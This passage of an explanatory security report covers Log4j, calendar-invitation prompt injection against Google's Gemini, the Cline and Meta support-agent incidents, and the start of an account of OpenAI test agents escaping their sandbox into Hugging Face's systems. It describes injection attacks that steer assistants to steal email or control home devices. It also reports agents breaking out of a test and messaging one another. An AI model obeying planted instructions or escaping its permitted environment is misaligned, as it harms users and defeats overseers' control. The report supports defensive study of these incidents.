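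Outsiders can also use this access to damage the log itself. According to the same page, false entries can hide malicious activity. The page also lists a now-fixed flaw in a sister library that let someone who could influence the logged data suppress individual records.

### A feature from 2013

Programmers have built Log4j into thousands of software packages. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) reports that over 8% of the packages in Maven, the largest Java package collection, use it. Log4j could treat some of the text it recorded as instructions, and prompt injection relies on a similar confusion of data with instructions.

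In July 2013, an outside contributor submitted the feature that caused the flaw, and the project accepted it within about a day. Prechelt and Fischer (2026), in *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis*, traced what happened next through the project's public records. They found no coding error, and the software worked as designed. The developers had overlooked that a mechanism meant for trusted settings also acted on log records.

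In November 2014 a user complained that Log4j was changing his log text. He asked for a way to turn this behaviour off and suggested making "off" the default. Discussion began 16 months later and included the project's four leading contributors. They added a way to turn the behaviour off but left it on by default. The user's proposal was closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and Prechelt and Fischer conclude that adopting it would have prevented the flaw.

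They blame a preference for more functions over fewer, both in Log4j and in the Java platform it runs on. Two of the four contributors read a draft and confirmed the facts and the causes. But the complaint had given the team only one of the two facts it needed, and the other was a property of Java that few programmers knew about.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) puts more emphasis on the project's lack of resources. The US government had set up the Board in February 2022, with members from government and industry, and Log4j was its first subject. The Board concluded that someone with the right experience could have found the flaw in 2013 through a focused review, but that the volunteers who ran the project had no resources for one. The developers told the Board that automated testing would not have caught the flaw.

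### Disclosure

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the Log4j project. The project develops its code in public, so anyone could see the repair under way from 29 November. A test version followed on 6 December.

On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. The foundation released its official fix early, on 10 December.

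Government analysts rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10, because an attack was easy and required neither privileges nor any action by the victim. The Cyber Safety Review Board found almost no sign that anyone had exploited it before 9 December. One company had seen activity on 1 and 2 December, but that activity matched the Alibaba engineer's test material. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare saw 400 attempts to exploit the flaw every second.

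By the end of December, researchers had found four more flaws. Three of them required another upgrade to the same version of the library, so staff who had just finished upgrading had to start again.

### Finding the copies

Most organisations used Log4j without having chosen it, because it was part of programs they had bought or built. It was sometimes inside another component, where common scanning tools had trouble finding it. Apache had no list of customers to warn, because anyone can download the library without registering. Many companies therefore had to wait for their suppliers to find out whether a product was affected and then fix it.

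A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so in theory it would have helped organisations find Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, and none reported using one for this purpose. The lists often lacked version numbers, and their formats differed too much for software to search them.

Finding a copy of Log4j also did not show whether it was dangerous. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning* describes Mirth Connect, a product whose version of Log4j had gone more than six years without updates. That version lacked the 2013 feature, so the main flaw did not affect it.

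One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year of full-time work for 16 people. The Board gave no total for the government or the economy, but it reported that the effort delayed other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. People keep finding the flaw and can reintroduce it, for instance by installing an old product or restoring an old version. In July 2022 many organisations had still not finished upgrading.

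### Why the Board knew of so few serious attacks

The Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, although it had expected to find serious harm. It generally found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it did hear of intrusions, including several ransomware cases between January and March 2022.

Part of the explanation may be that the danger was smaller than the number of attempts implied. Security companies and researchers were also probing the internet, and defenders often could not tell them from attackers. Akamai, which carries a large share of web traffic, attributed about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors. The confusion has lasted, and GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports that about three fifths of the traffic it labelled as Log4j exploitation in one week in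 August came from a commercial vulnerability management service. Some attempts would also have failed even against vulnerable systems, because many organisations restrict which outside machines their servers may contact.

The response probably also helped. Israel's national cyber agency saw about three million attempts and told the Board that it had closed the flaw relatively quickly by assigning staff to critical infrastructure organisations. But the Board found that few organisations could respond at the speed required, so a fast response can explain only some of the result.

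Reporting was mostly voluntary, and many organisations did not collect information on Log4j attacks. Thomas Pace, whose company sells security for industrial devices, told Industrial Cyber that operators rarely know what software their devices run and that undetected attacks may still have happened (*CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a case that became public four months later supports his claim.

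*Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022), by CISA and the FBI, describes that case. CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, had ordered federal agencies in December 2021 to deal with the flaw within two weeks, but attackers used it to enter one agency's network as early as February 2022. CISA noticed the intrusion in April while reviewing older network records, and its staff worked at the agency from mid-June to mid-July. The Board published its report on 11 July, while CISA's staff were still there. The Board either had not heard of the intrusion or did not consider it significant, and neither document makes clear which.

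Limited reporting therefore hid at least one serious intrusion, and probably others. It explains the absence of disasters less well, because an attack that cut off electricity would have been hard to conceal. The Board's finding is thus good evidence that nothing of that kind had happened by July 2022, but poor evidence about quiet theft or spying.

### How many copies remain

No official or scholarly count of the vulnerable copies still running seems to exist, for much the same reason that organisations struggled to find the copies in their own systems. The available figures measure other things.

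The most recent broad measure, Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025), reports that 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 still had the flaw, four years after a safe version became available. The share was 43% soon after the disclosure, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Sonatype runs Maven's central download site, so it can see which versions programmers download, but it also sells tools for managing risks like this flaw.

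The number of downloads doesn't show how many copies are running, because an automated system may fetch the same file every time it rebuilds a program. Some of those programs are also never exposed to the internet. A 2023 analysis by the security company Veracode, reported in ITPro's *Log4j*, gives a closer estimate because it examined applications. About 2.8% of them, or roughly 1,070, had the original flaw.

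In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026), Singh, Yadav and colleagues measured attempts to exploit the flaw by recording traffic to 209 internet addresses in India. These addresses hosted no services, so none of the attempts could succeed. In 2023, six source addresses in Poland accounted for about 95% of the traffic. A high count in a given year may therefore reflect one persistent operator more than a general rise in attacks.

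| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Share of Log4j downloads with the flaw (Sonatype data) | 43% |
| 2023 | Share of 38,278 applications containing Log4j that had the original flaw (Veracode data) | 2.8% |
| 2025 | Share of 299,643,258 Log4j downloads with the flaw (Sonatype data) | 13% |
| December 2021 to October 2025 | Connections carrying attempts to the Indian addresses (Singh and colleagues) | 704,407 |

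The fall from 43% to 13% is progress, but old versions can stay in use for a long time. *Do Developers Depend on Deprecated Library Versions?* (2025), which used data up to 2023, found projects still relying on the first version of Log4j, for which support ended in 2015. The main 2021 flaw does not affect that version, but its continued use makes the Board's forecast of a decade seem reasonable.

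### A software flaw and an excess permission

The systems that accepted the stolen credentials at Target and Okta were working correctly. Log4j itself was faulty because it acted on instructions in the text it logged, so a review of every account in a company would have missed the flaw.

Excess permissions and software flaws need different fixes. An organisation that has granted an excess permission can usually withdraw it the same day. A software flaw is present in every copy of the affected version. The maintainers have to write a fix, and then each organisation has to find its copies and update them.

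Singh and colleagues call the Log4j flaw a limitation of the design, which did not separate trusted from untrusted input, so it was not an ordinary programming mistake. Log4j was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but it acted on requests in text written by strangers and had the same rights as the program that used it.

Those rights affected how much an attacker gained. At the federal agency, the vulnerable server ran under a service account with administrator rights, so the attackers gained those rights when they took the server. According to CISA and the FBI, they then stole credentials, created their own administrator account and reached the machine that controls logins for the network. An upgrade would have blocked this way in. Least privilege would not have kept the attackers out, but a service account with fewer rights would have given them more work to do after they took the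 first server.

Upgrading Log4j also doesn't protect the other programs that read its logs. Apache Logging Services distinguishes destinations that only store or display a log from those that reinterpret its text and act on it, such as a spreadsheet that treats an entry as a formula. The project takes responsibility for producing well-formed logs, and leaves whoever connects the second kind of destination responsible for handling them safely. This division is fair because the maintainers cannot know every program that will read a log. But a company with a fully repaired copy of Log4j can recreate the same kind of problem by sending its logs to a program that acts on text written by strangers.

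## Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini assistant, 2025 and 2026

Log4j acted on instructions in text that strangers had written. An AI assistant that reads a calendar can make a similar mistake, because anyone who sends an invitation can put instructions in it, written in ordinary sentences. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers reported using invitations to manipulate Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google fixed the flaws they described.

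### Who can write to a calendar

People use invitations to arrange meetings with strangers, so a calendar has to accept some text from outsiders. Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, expect most people to keep the default. Google warns that the "known senders" setting may reveal to other senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could deter people from choosing it. The setting also does little against attackers the user knows, such as a boss, a colleague or a former friend.

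Companies tend to check calendar invitations less carefully than email. The security company Rapid7 warns that calendar files often get past the defences that companies use for messages and attachments. *Google varnar* (Regen, 2026) reports that Google warned in June 2026 of scams that appear among users' meetings and reminders, such as a false notice that a subscription is about to renew.

A scam of this kind works only if a person believes it and clicks a link or calls a number. An assistant removes some of that protection because it reads every relevant entry when the user asks about the day's meetings, including entries that strangers wrote. It may also have permission to read the user's email, open apps on a phone or control heating and windows at home. A stranger who can add one line to the calendar has none of those permissions, but that line could get the assistant to use them on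 the stranger's behalf, making it a confused deputy.

### The 2025 study

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and phone apps and the version built into Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. They described 14 attacks. Most began with an invitation, and some with an email or a shared document. The victim set off the attack by asking the assistant an ordinary question, such as one about upcoming meetings.

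Not all 14 attacks were new demonstrations. The researchers relied on someone else's earlier work for disinformation, and they presented phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out. They sorted the attacks into five classes by what the planted text affected.

| Class | What the planted text affects | Possible results | Risk rating | Rating with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
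| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing | Medium to very high | Very low to medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | What the assistant remembers in later conversations | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | The calendar's own functions | Deleted or false events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Another part of the assistant, such as home controls | Opened windows, lights or a boiler switched on | High to critical | Low to medium |
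| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Stolen emails, live video of the user | Medium to critical | Very low to medium |

The last two classes matter most here because the attack spreads beyond the calendar. Gemini used one model to plan the work and assign tasks to separate agents for calendar, email and home devices. Google allowed only the planning model to start an agent, and kept each agent's working material private. But the agents still had to report their results, and a calendar agent's results include event titles that outsiders wrote. Okta's support system was also separate, but customers' tokens still ended up in it.

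### How the risk scores work

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score the likelihood of an attack on six factors, each from 0 to 3, where a higher number means that the attack is easier. They then take the average:

- 2.4 or more is "very likely"
- 1.8 up to 2.4 is "likely"
- 1.2 up to 1.8 is "moderately likely"
- 0.6 up to 1.2 is "unlikely"
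- anything lower is "very unlikely"

The impact rating is the worst of four ratings, which measure harm to the user's money, daily routine, safety and privacy on a scale from negligible to critical. For example, a loss of less than $100 is minor, and one of more than $10,000 is critical. A grid combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

To steal a user's emails, for example, an attacker needs an ordinary laptop (3), the computing skills of a graduate (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attack can happen at any time (3), takes less than a day to prepare (3) and depends on a routine question from the user (2). The six scores average 2.5, which is "very likely". The researchers rate the loss of emails as critical for privacy, and on their grid this combination of likelihood and impact is a critical risk.

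The researchers gave 13 of the 14 threats the same likelihood, so the risk ratings of those 13 differ only because of impact. The exception was phishing, which needs more help from the victim. Ten of the 14 threats (71%) were rated high or worse. The paper's figure of 73% matches 11 of the 15 rows in its table, which seems to list video streaming twice.

All these ratings are the researchers' judgements. "Very likely" means that an attack looks easy to carry out. The researchers did not measure how common such attacks are or how often they succeed. The ratings are also not entirely consistent. The researchers describe the impact of disinformation as minor, which would make it a medium risk on their grid, but they list it as low.

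The demonstrations are a better reason to take the study seriously than the scores, because they show that people without specialist AI skills or expensive equipment could make a widely available assistant act against its user.

### What user confirmation changes

With user confirmation, the assistant asks before it acts, for instance before it opens a window. Nassi and colleagues did not score confirmation by itself, but their method allows a rough calculation. An attacker would need the victim to approve the action as well as ask a routine question. Phishing, which relies on the victim to type in personal details, scores 0 for user interaction, so the middle column below gives the email theft the same score. The last column shows the researchers' own scores for a set of five defences.

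| Factor | No added defences | Confirmation only (illustration) | Five defences together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.17** | **1.17** |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Risk of email theft | Critical | Very high | Medium |

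Confirmation lowers the risk by one step, from critical to very high. A score of 1 for user interaction would give an average of 2.33 and the same result. This seems a small change for a measure that can stop an attack completely, but the method averages six factors, so each counts for only a sixth of the total. Multiplying them would give much more weight to a barrier that an attacker cannot get past.

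How well confirmation works depends on whether people read the question. A user who has asked about tomorrow's meetings would probably refuse a request to open the bedroom window, but one who approves a dozen calendar changes a day may approve another without looking. Designers therefore have to keep confirmations rare by deciding in advance which actions are sensitive.

The five defences in the last column are requiring confirmation for actions that draw on outside material, separating the agents' working material, checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules, limiting how many tools can run at once, and comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. If the two outcomes differ, the assistant asks the user. This could cause many unnecessary questions, because a genuine invitation is also supposed to change what the assistant does.

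Nassi and colleagues judged that an attacker facing all five defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. They therefore lowered their rating of every threat to between very low and medium. They left the user interaction score at 2, so the lower ratings come entirely from the extra work they expect the attacker to do.

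The improvement is also uncertain. The average of 1.17 is just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", so one more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33 and make email theft a high risk instead of a medium one. The researchers estimated these scores by considering what an attacker would need, and did not test an assistant that had all five defences.

They also recommended telling users what the assistant has done and offering a way to reverse it. They left this out of the new scores because it comes after the attack. It would let a user close a window that the attack had opened, but not undo the theft of an email.

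### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google listed three main changes:

- **Confirmations.** Users must approve potentially risky operations that involve their Workspace data (Workspace is Google's office software), several apps at once or the control of devices.
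- **Links.** Google improved its detection of suspicious web addresses, which an attacker could use to send a user's data elsewhere, and the assistant removes them.
- **Classifiers.** These are programs trained on examples to recognise malicious instructions and filter them out.

A classifier helps only if it recognises the harmful text. Confirmations and link rules can still work when the classifier misses it, because they apply to what the assistant is about to do. Google (2025) said such layers are meant to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot. The researchers' lower scores rest on similar reasoning.

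Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations, and that this confirmed its defences were robust. It gave no success rates in the statement, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on working products.

### A second calendar flaw

SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported on 19 January that the security company Miggo had found another calendar flaw, which had already been fixed. An invitation could lead Gemini to put a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies, the invitation's sender could have read that event.

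By Miggo's own account, the user first had to ask Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Miggo nevertheless wrote that the attack required no direct user interaction, and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* repeated the claim. Nassi and colleagues would score the user's question as 2 rather than 3, but their method would probably still rate the flaw as very high, the same as their own theft of meeting details.

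Google was already using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts when Miggo found the flaw. Miggo says this failed because the planted text resembled a request the user might reasonably have made. A request to summarize Saturday's meetings can have the same wording whether it comes from the user or from a stranger who may want to spy. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two, because that requires information about who wrote the request and who will be able to read the result.

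Miggo did not say when it ran its test. A date in its example fits July 2025, a few weeks after Google's statement to Nassi and colleagues. If Miggo ran the test then, at least the first round of new defences did not fix the flaw.

Google may have blocked thousands of other attacks that outsiders cannot count, so a single missed one does not show that its filter is useless. But attackers can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of malicious invitations and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts would not be independent, and 100 strange invitations ought to attract attention. Even so, a filter with a low error rate protects much less well against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt, so designers also limit what an agent may do, regardless of what it reads.

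The flaw also exposed a weakness in deciding which actions need confirmation. Creating an event looks harmless, unlike deleting one, and so does summarising the user's own meetings for the user. A reviewer who considered each action alone could easily have approved both, but together they caused harm because the summary ended up where someone else could read it.

SecurityWeek reported that researchers at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, found another flaw involving a different everyday channel, and that Google fixed the flaw in November 2025 by improving its classifiers. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

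### Google's defences in 2026

Google's most recent detailed account of these defences appears to be *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026), in which Gavish calls the problem "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". David C took the same view in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, describes a continuous cycle in which staff, automated tools and outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google catalogues each one. Software then generates variations, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers and to train Gemini to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. Staff can change confirmations, link rules and limits on combining tools through settings, so Google can respond to a new attack before it has retrained the classifiers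 or Gemini.

Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. This is a good test of whether a particular defence adds anything, but the simulated attacks are variations on ones Google already knows about, so the results are weaker evidence of how the defence would handle a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that training Gemini in this way has made attacks succeed less often, but does not say how often they still succeed. The only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in the generation of artificial examples, which are used for training and testing.

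Google has also replaced the models behind the assistants in the 2025 study, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a much newer model on 30 September 2026. The study's ratings therefore describe an assistant that people no longer use, although a calendar still has to accept text from strangers. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark of business tasks is the only known one to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that attacks on the newer models are harder but still possible.

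## AI agents that handle support requests: Cline and Meta in 2026

Nassi and colleagues tried their calendar attacks only on their own accounts and devices. In two incidents in 2026, outsiders harmed real users by exploiting weaknesses around an AI agent. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had an agent that sorted bug reports from the public. Meta, which owns Instagram, had one that helped people who had lost access to their accounts. Anyone could send either agent a request, and each agent worked close to a function that attackers could use to do serious harm. At Cline this function was publishing new releases, and at Meta it was resetting passwords.

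### Cline's agent for bug reports

Cline develops its tool in public on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug there, and someone then has to read, judge and answer the report. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the company gave the first part of this work to an AI agent on 21 December 2025.

The agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude, had few formal permissions. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it could edit bug reports. It could also run commands on the machine it ran on, which is more than an agent needs to label and answer reports.

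A separate automated process built a test version of the software every night and held the credentials for publishing it. Cline had not fully separated this process from the agent, so a stranger who misled the agent with a bug report could then interfere with the nightly process and obtain its credentials. The invented company with the shared payroll folder had the same kind of problem. Someone reviewing only the agent's GitHub permissions would have found little wrong.

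The nightly credentials also gave more access than necessary. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they gave the same access as the credentials for ordinary releases. If they had worked only for test versions, a thief could have reached only the people who had chosen to install those versions.

### A warning that nobody answered

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, 11 days after the agent started work. He kept trying to reach the company until his last email on 7 February, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Cline acknowledges that it did not address the report until Khan published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first message. It then removed the faulty process within 30 minutes.

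The repair was simple enough to take half an hour, but it was delayed because nobody at Cline acted on the message. A company can prevent such delays fairly easily by making one person responsible for security reports and passing any unanswered report to someone else after a few days.

Researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, because publication also informs attackers. Waiting longer would probably not have protected Cline's users. The same timeline records suspicious bug reports from an unknown account between 28 and 31 January, so somebody else seems to have found the weakness while Khan's report was still private. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan says he tested the weakness only on a copy of Cline's project. It is unclear whether whoever filed the January reports also published the altered release in February.

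### The credential that stayed active

Removing the agent closed this route to attackers, but someone might already have copied the release credentials, so Cline began replacing them on 9 February. It replaced the two for publishing releases on marketplaces for code editor add-ons. The third was for npm, a public collection of software packages where Cline published a command-line version of its tool.

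Cline deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. Its staff then checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active credentials because it did not list the exposed one.

Okta's investigators had made a similar mistake when they searched only one kind of log record. It would have been better for Cline to try the old credential and confirm that npm refused it, because that test works even if nobody knows which page lists which credentials. But staff would have had to know exactly which credential had leaked, and they had already confused two of them. Deleting every npm credential and creating new ones would have avoided this problem, though it would have interrupted some work.

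The partial replacement still protected many people. Code editors get Cline's tool from the two marketplaces, and Cline had announced more than five million of these installations. The command-line version was much less widely used, with around 90,000 downloads a week according to a security company's report quoted in the AI Incident Database.

### The altered release

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Without asking the user, it installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that people run on their own computers. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

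Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, put the number of downloads at about 4,000. That is roughly normal for Cline, which at 90,000 downloads a week would average about 4,300 in eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft's security researchers did notice a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

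OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public database's copy of Cline's security advisory, lists the severity as low. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs noted that the altered release did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline also reported no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed.

The "low" rating is a fair guide to how much cleaning up users have to do, but a poor measure of how badly Cline's release process had failed. The damage was small only because the intruder chose a mostly harmless addition. The same credential would have let them publish something that stole passwords, and Khan had warned that a malicious update could run on the computer of every developer whose copy updated automatically.

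Cline revoked the credential and changed how it publishes on npm. npm now verifies that a release comes from Cline's own automated process, and users can check a record of its origin. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* says this stricter process was already in place before the attack, but the advisory's wording suggests that Cline adopted it afterwards. The practical advice is the same either way. Plate told The Hacker News that maintainers should also disable publishing with the older kind of credential, because the stricter method gives little protection while npm still accepts the old credentials.

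### Instagram account recovery

In March 2026 Meta expanded its AI customer support on Facebook and Instagram. It promoted the service as "solutions, not just suggestions", according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. The support agent could explain how to recover an account, and could also email a password reset link if a user who had lost access asked for one.

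Many users had wanted more help of this kind. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general wrote to Meta to demand "immediate action" on account takeovers and lockouts (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). The letter, published by the attorneys general's national association (NAAG, 2024), quotes a business owner who had lost an Instagram account and could not get an answer from the company. A tool that responds immediately and can act is a sensible response to such complaints, but it has to verify the identity of the person it is helping.

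From 17 April to 31 May 2026, outsiders were sometimes able to obtain reset links for other people's accounts, choose new passwords and log in. The accounts they took over reportedly included those of the Obama White House, which briefly displayed pro-Iranian images, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Others had usernames that were valuable because they were short or common words. SecurityWeek reported that criminals had sold some of the stolen accounts.

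Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) put the number at "at least" 20,225, but the true number may be lower. Meta called its count of 37 Nebraskans an upper bound in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. Meta presumably counted the national total the same way.

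The Nebraska figure covers people whose password was reset through the tool, whose account had no two-factor login and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta said a reset link was not enough to get into an account with two-factor login, but Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the attackers could complete the two-factor step. He may have meant the code that the chatbot reportedly sent to confirm an email address, which is separate from the check that users turn on to protect logins.

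Intruders could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and might also have entered linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Most early reports said that attackers had talked a chatbot into helping them. Computing wrote that they had persuaded it to change an account's recovery details, and Whittaker wrote that they had repeatedly tricked it. Meta's letter instead states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in "a separate code path" meant the system did not check whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, followed Meta's explanation.

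The two explanations are partly compatible. Reporters relied on videos and messages that hackers had shared. These are good evidence of how easy the takeovers were, but they show only what someone typed and what the chatbot replied, not which checks Meta's other software made or failed to make. Meta can examine its own code and records, and it would risk legal trouble by misleading a state attorney general. But it also has an interest in keeping blame away from its AI products. In its later *Notice of security incident* (2026) to users, it attributed the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI.

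Meta's explanation of the cause seems more likely. If no check existed, attackers didn't need to deceive the chatbot, because it was meant to send reset links to people who asked for them. A conversation also gives a chatbot little basis for determining who owns an account, whereas ordinary software can reliably check an email address against the account's records. But it is generous to say that the tool worked properly, because an agent's design includes its connections to other systems, and Meta connected the chatbot to password resets without making sure that something verified the requester's right to the account.

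The explanation affects which repair would work.

| Repair | If attackers persuaded the chatbot | If the email check was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Train the chatbot to refuse suspicious requests | Helps, but attackers can reword a request | Leaves the check missing |
| Have ordinary software reject an address that is not on the account | Works, unless the chatbot can also change the address on the account | Repairs the cause |
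| Stop the chatbot from starting password resets | Works, but genuine users lose quick help | Works, with the same cost |

A company that blamed the chatbot might spend months making it stricter and still leave the email check missing. The email check is also much easier to test, because an engineer can enter an address that does not belong to an account and see whether the software rejects it. Testing the chatbot is less conclusive, since it may accept such a request even after refusing ten others.

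The second repair may not be enough, because descriptions of the attack differ. SecurityWeek and Computing reported that the chatbot linked the attacker's email address to the account, while Meta said that a reset link was sent to an address that was not on the account. If the chatbot could add an attacker's address to the account, that address would then pass the check. Meta would also have to protect changes of email address, for instance by requiring approval from the old address.

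A strict check can also lock out genuine users. Someone who takes over an Instagram account may replace its email address, so the real owner has to ask for help from an address that no longer matches. Meta's letter refers to addresses "not previously associated" with an account, so Meta may intend to accept an owner's earlier address. People who have lost access to all their old addresses will need some other proof of identity, and probably a person to review it.

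### Rights, warnings and repairs compared

| | Cline | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Read code, edit bug reports, run commands | Start a password reset |
| What outsiders gained | The ability to publish a release | Access to other people's accounts |
| Known warning to the company | Private report 39 days before the repair | None about this tool |
| First known sign of misuse | Suspicious bug reports on 28 January | Account takeovers from 17 April |
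| Who noticed | Outside researchers, within minutes of the release | Meta, on the weekend when well-known accounts showed signs of takeover |
| How long users were exposed | About eight hours | About six weeks |
| First repair | Removed the agent, replaced two of three credentials | Turned off the tool, cancelled its unused reset links |

Cline's agent had no permission to publish, but it was dangerous because it was poorly separated from a process that did. Meta's agent had a powerful function from the start. Someone reviewing permissions would have identified Meta's agent as the riskier one, but might have assumed that other software checked the email address.

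Cline had a specific warning, but the public record does not show that Meta had one. The attorneys general had written about takeovers in general two years before the incident, so they could not have warned Meta about a missing check in a later tool. On 1 June, Tangermann reported that 404 Media, a technology news site, had reviewed messages suggesting that people in hacker groups had known of the flaw for several months. If so, either they knew of it before 17 April or Meta's start date is too late.

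Both companies could have detected the misuse sooner. Likhith reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged Cline's altered release at 11:40 UTC (3:40 a.m. Pacific time), 14 minutes after publication. StepSecurity sells such monitoring, but its times are consistent with those Cline gave. The altered version stayed up for nearly eight hours after that, and people downloaded it about 500 times an hour on average. Alerting someone on duty at Cline to every new release, even at night, might have prevented most of those downloads, because the staff would have known that they had not published anything.

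Meta's 20,225 cases come to about 450 a day, probably too few to stand out among all the password resets on a service of Instagram's size. The mismatched addresses were a much clearer sign. If a reset link should go only to an address on the account, Meta could have set an alarm for the first one sent anywhere else. That alarm would have to run separately from the recovery software, which lacked the address check.

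Once Meta knew of the flaw, it revoked access more thoroughly than Cline had. On the day of the discovery it cancelled every unused link that the faulty path had produced, so its staff did not have to work out which ones attackers held. It also made the owners of all potentially affected accounts prove their identity before they could log in again, which was necessary because cancelling a link does not remove someone who has already used it. Revoking access was easier for Meta because it had issued the links itself, while Cline had to manage its credential through another company's website. Despite Meta's measures, Whittaker noted reports that some takeovers were continuing on 3 June.

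Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that it would repair the email check before relaunching the tool, and that it was reviewing similar recovery processes in its other services.

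## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Outsiders started the incidents at Cline and Meta, but no one asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained internal data and credentials for several services.

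### The test and the intrusion

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It put the agents in isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

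The agents went through two routine services. One, at OpenAI, supplied software packages to the test machines and was the only network connection the agents were supposed to have. The other, at Hugging Face, processes the datasets that users upload. Besides access to these services, the agents needed to exploit software flaws, some previously unknown, so a review of permissions alone would have missed part of the danger, as it would have with Log4j.

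| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for others, and some forbidden internet access |
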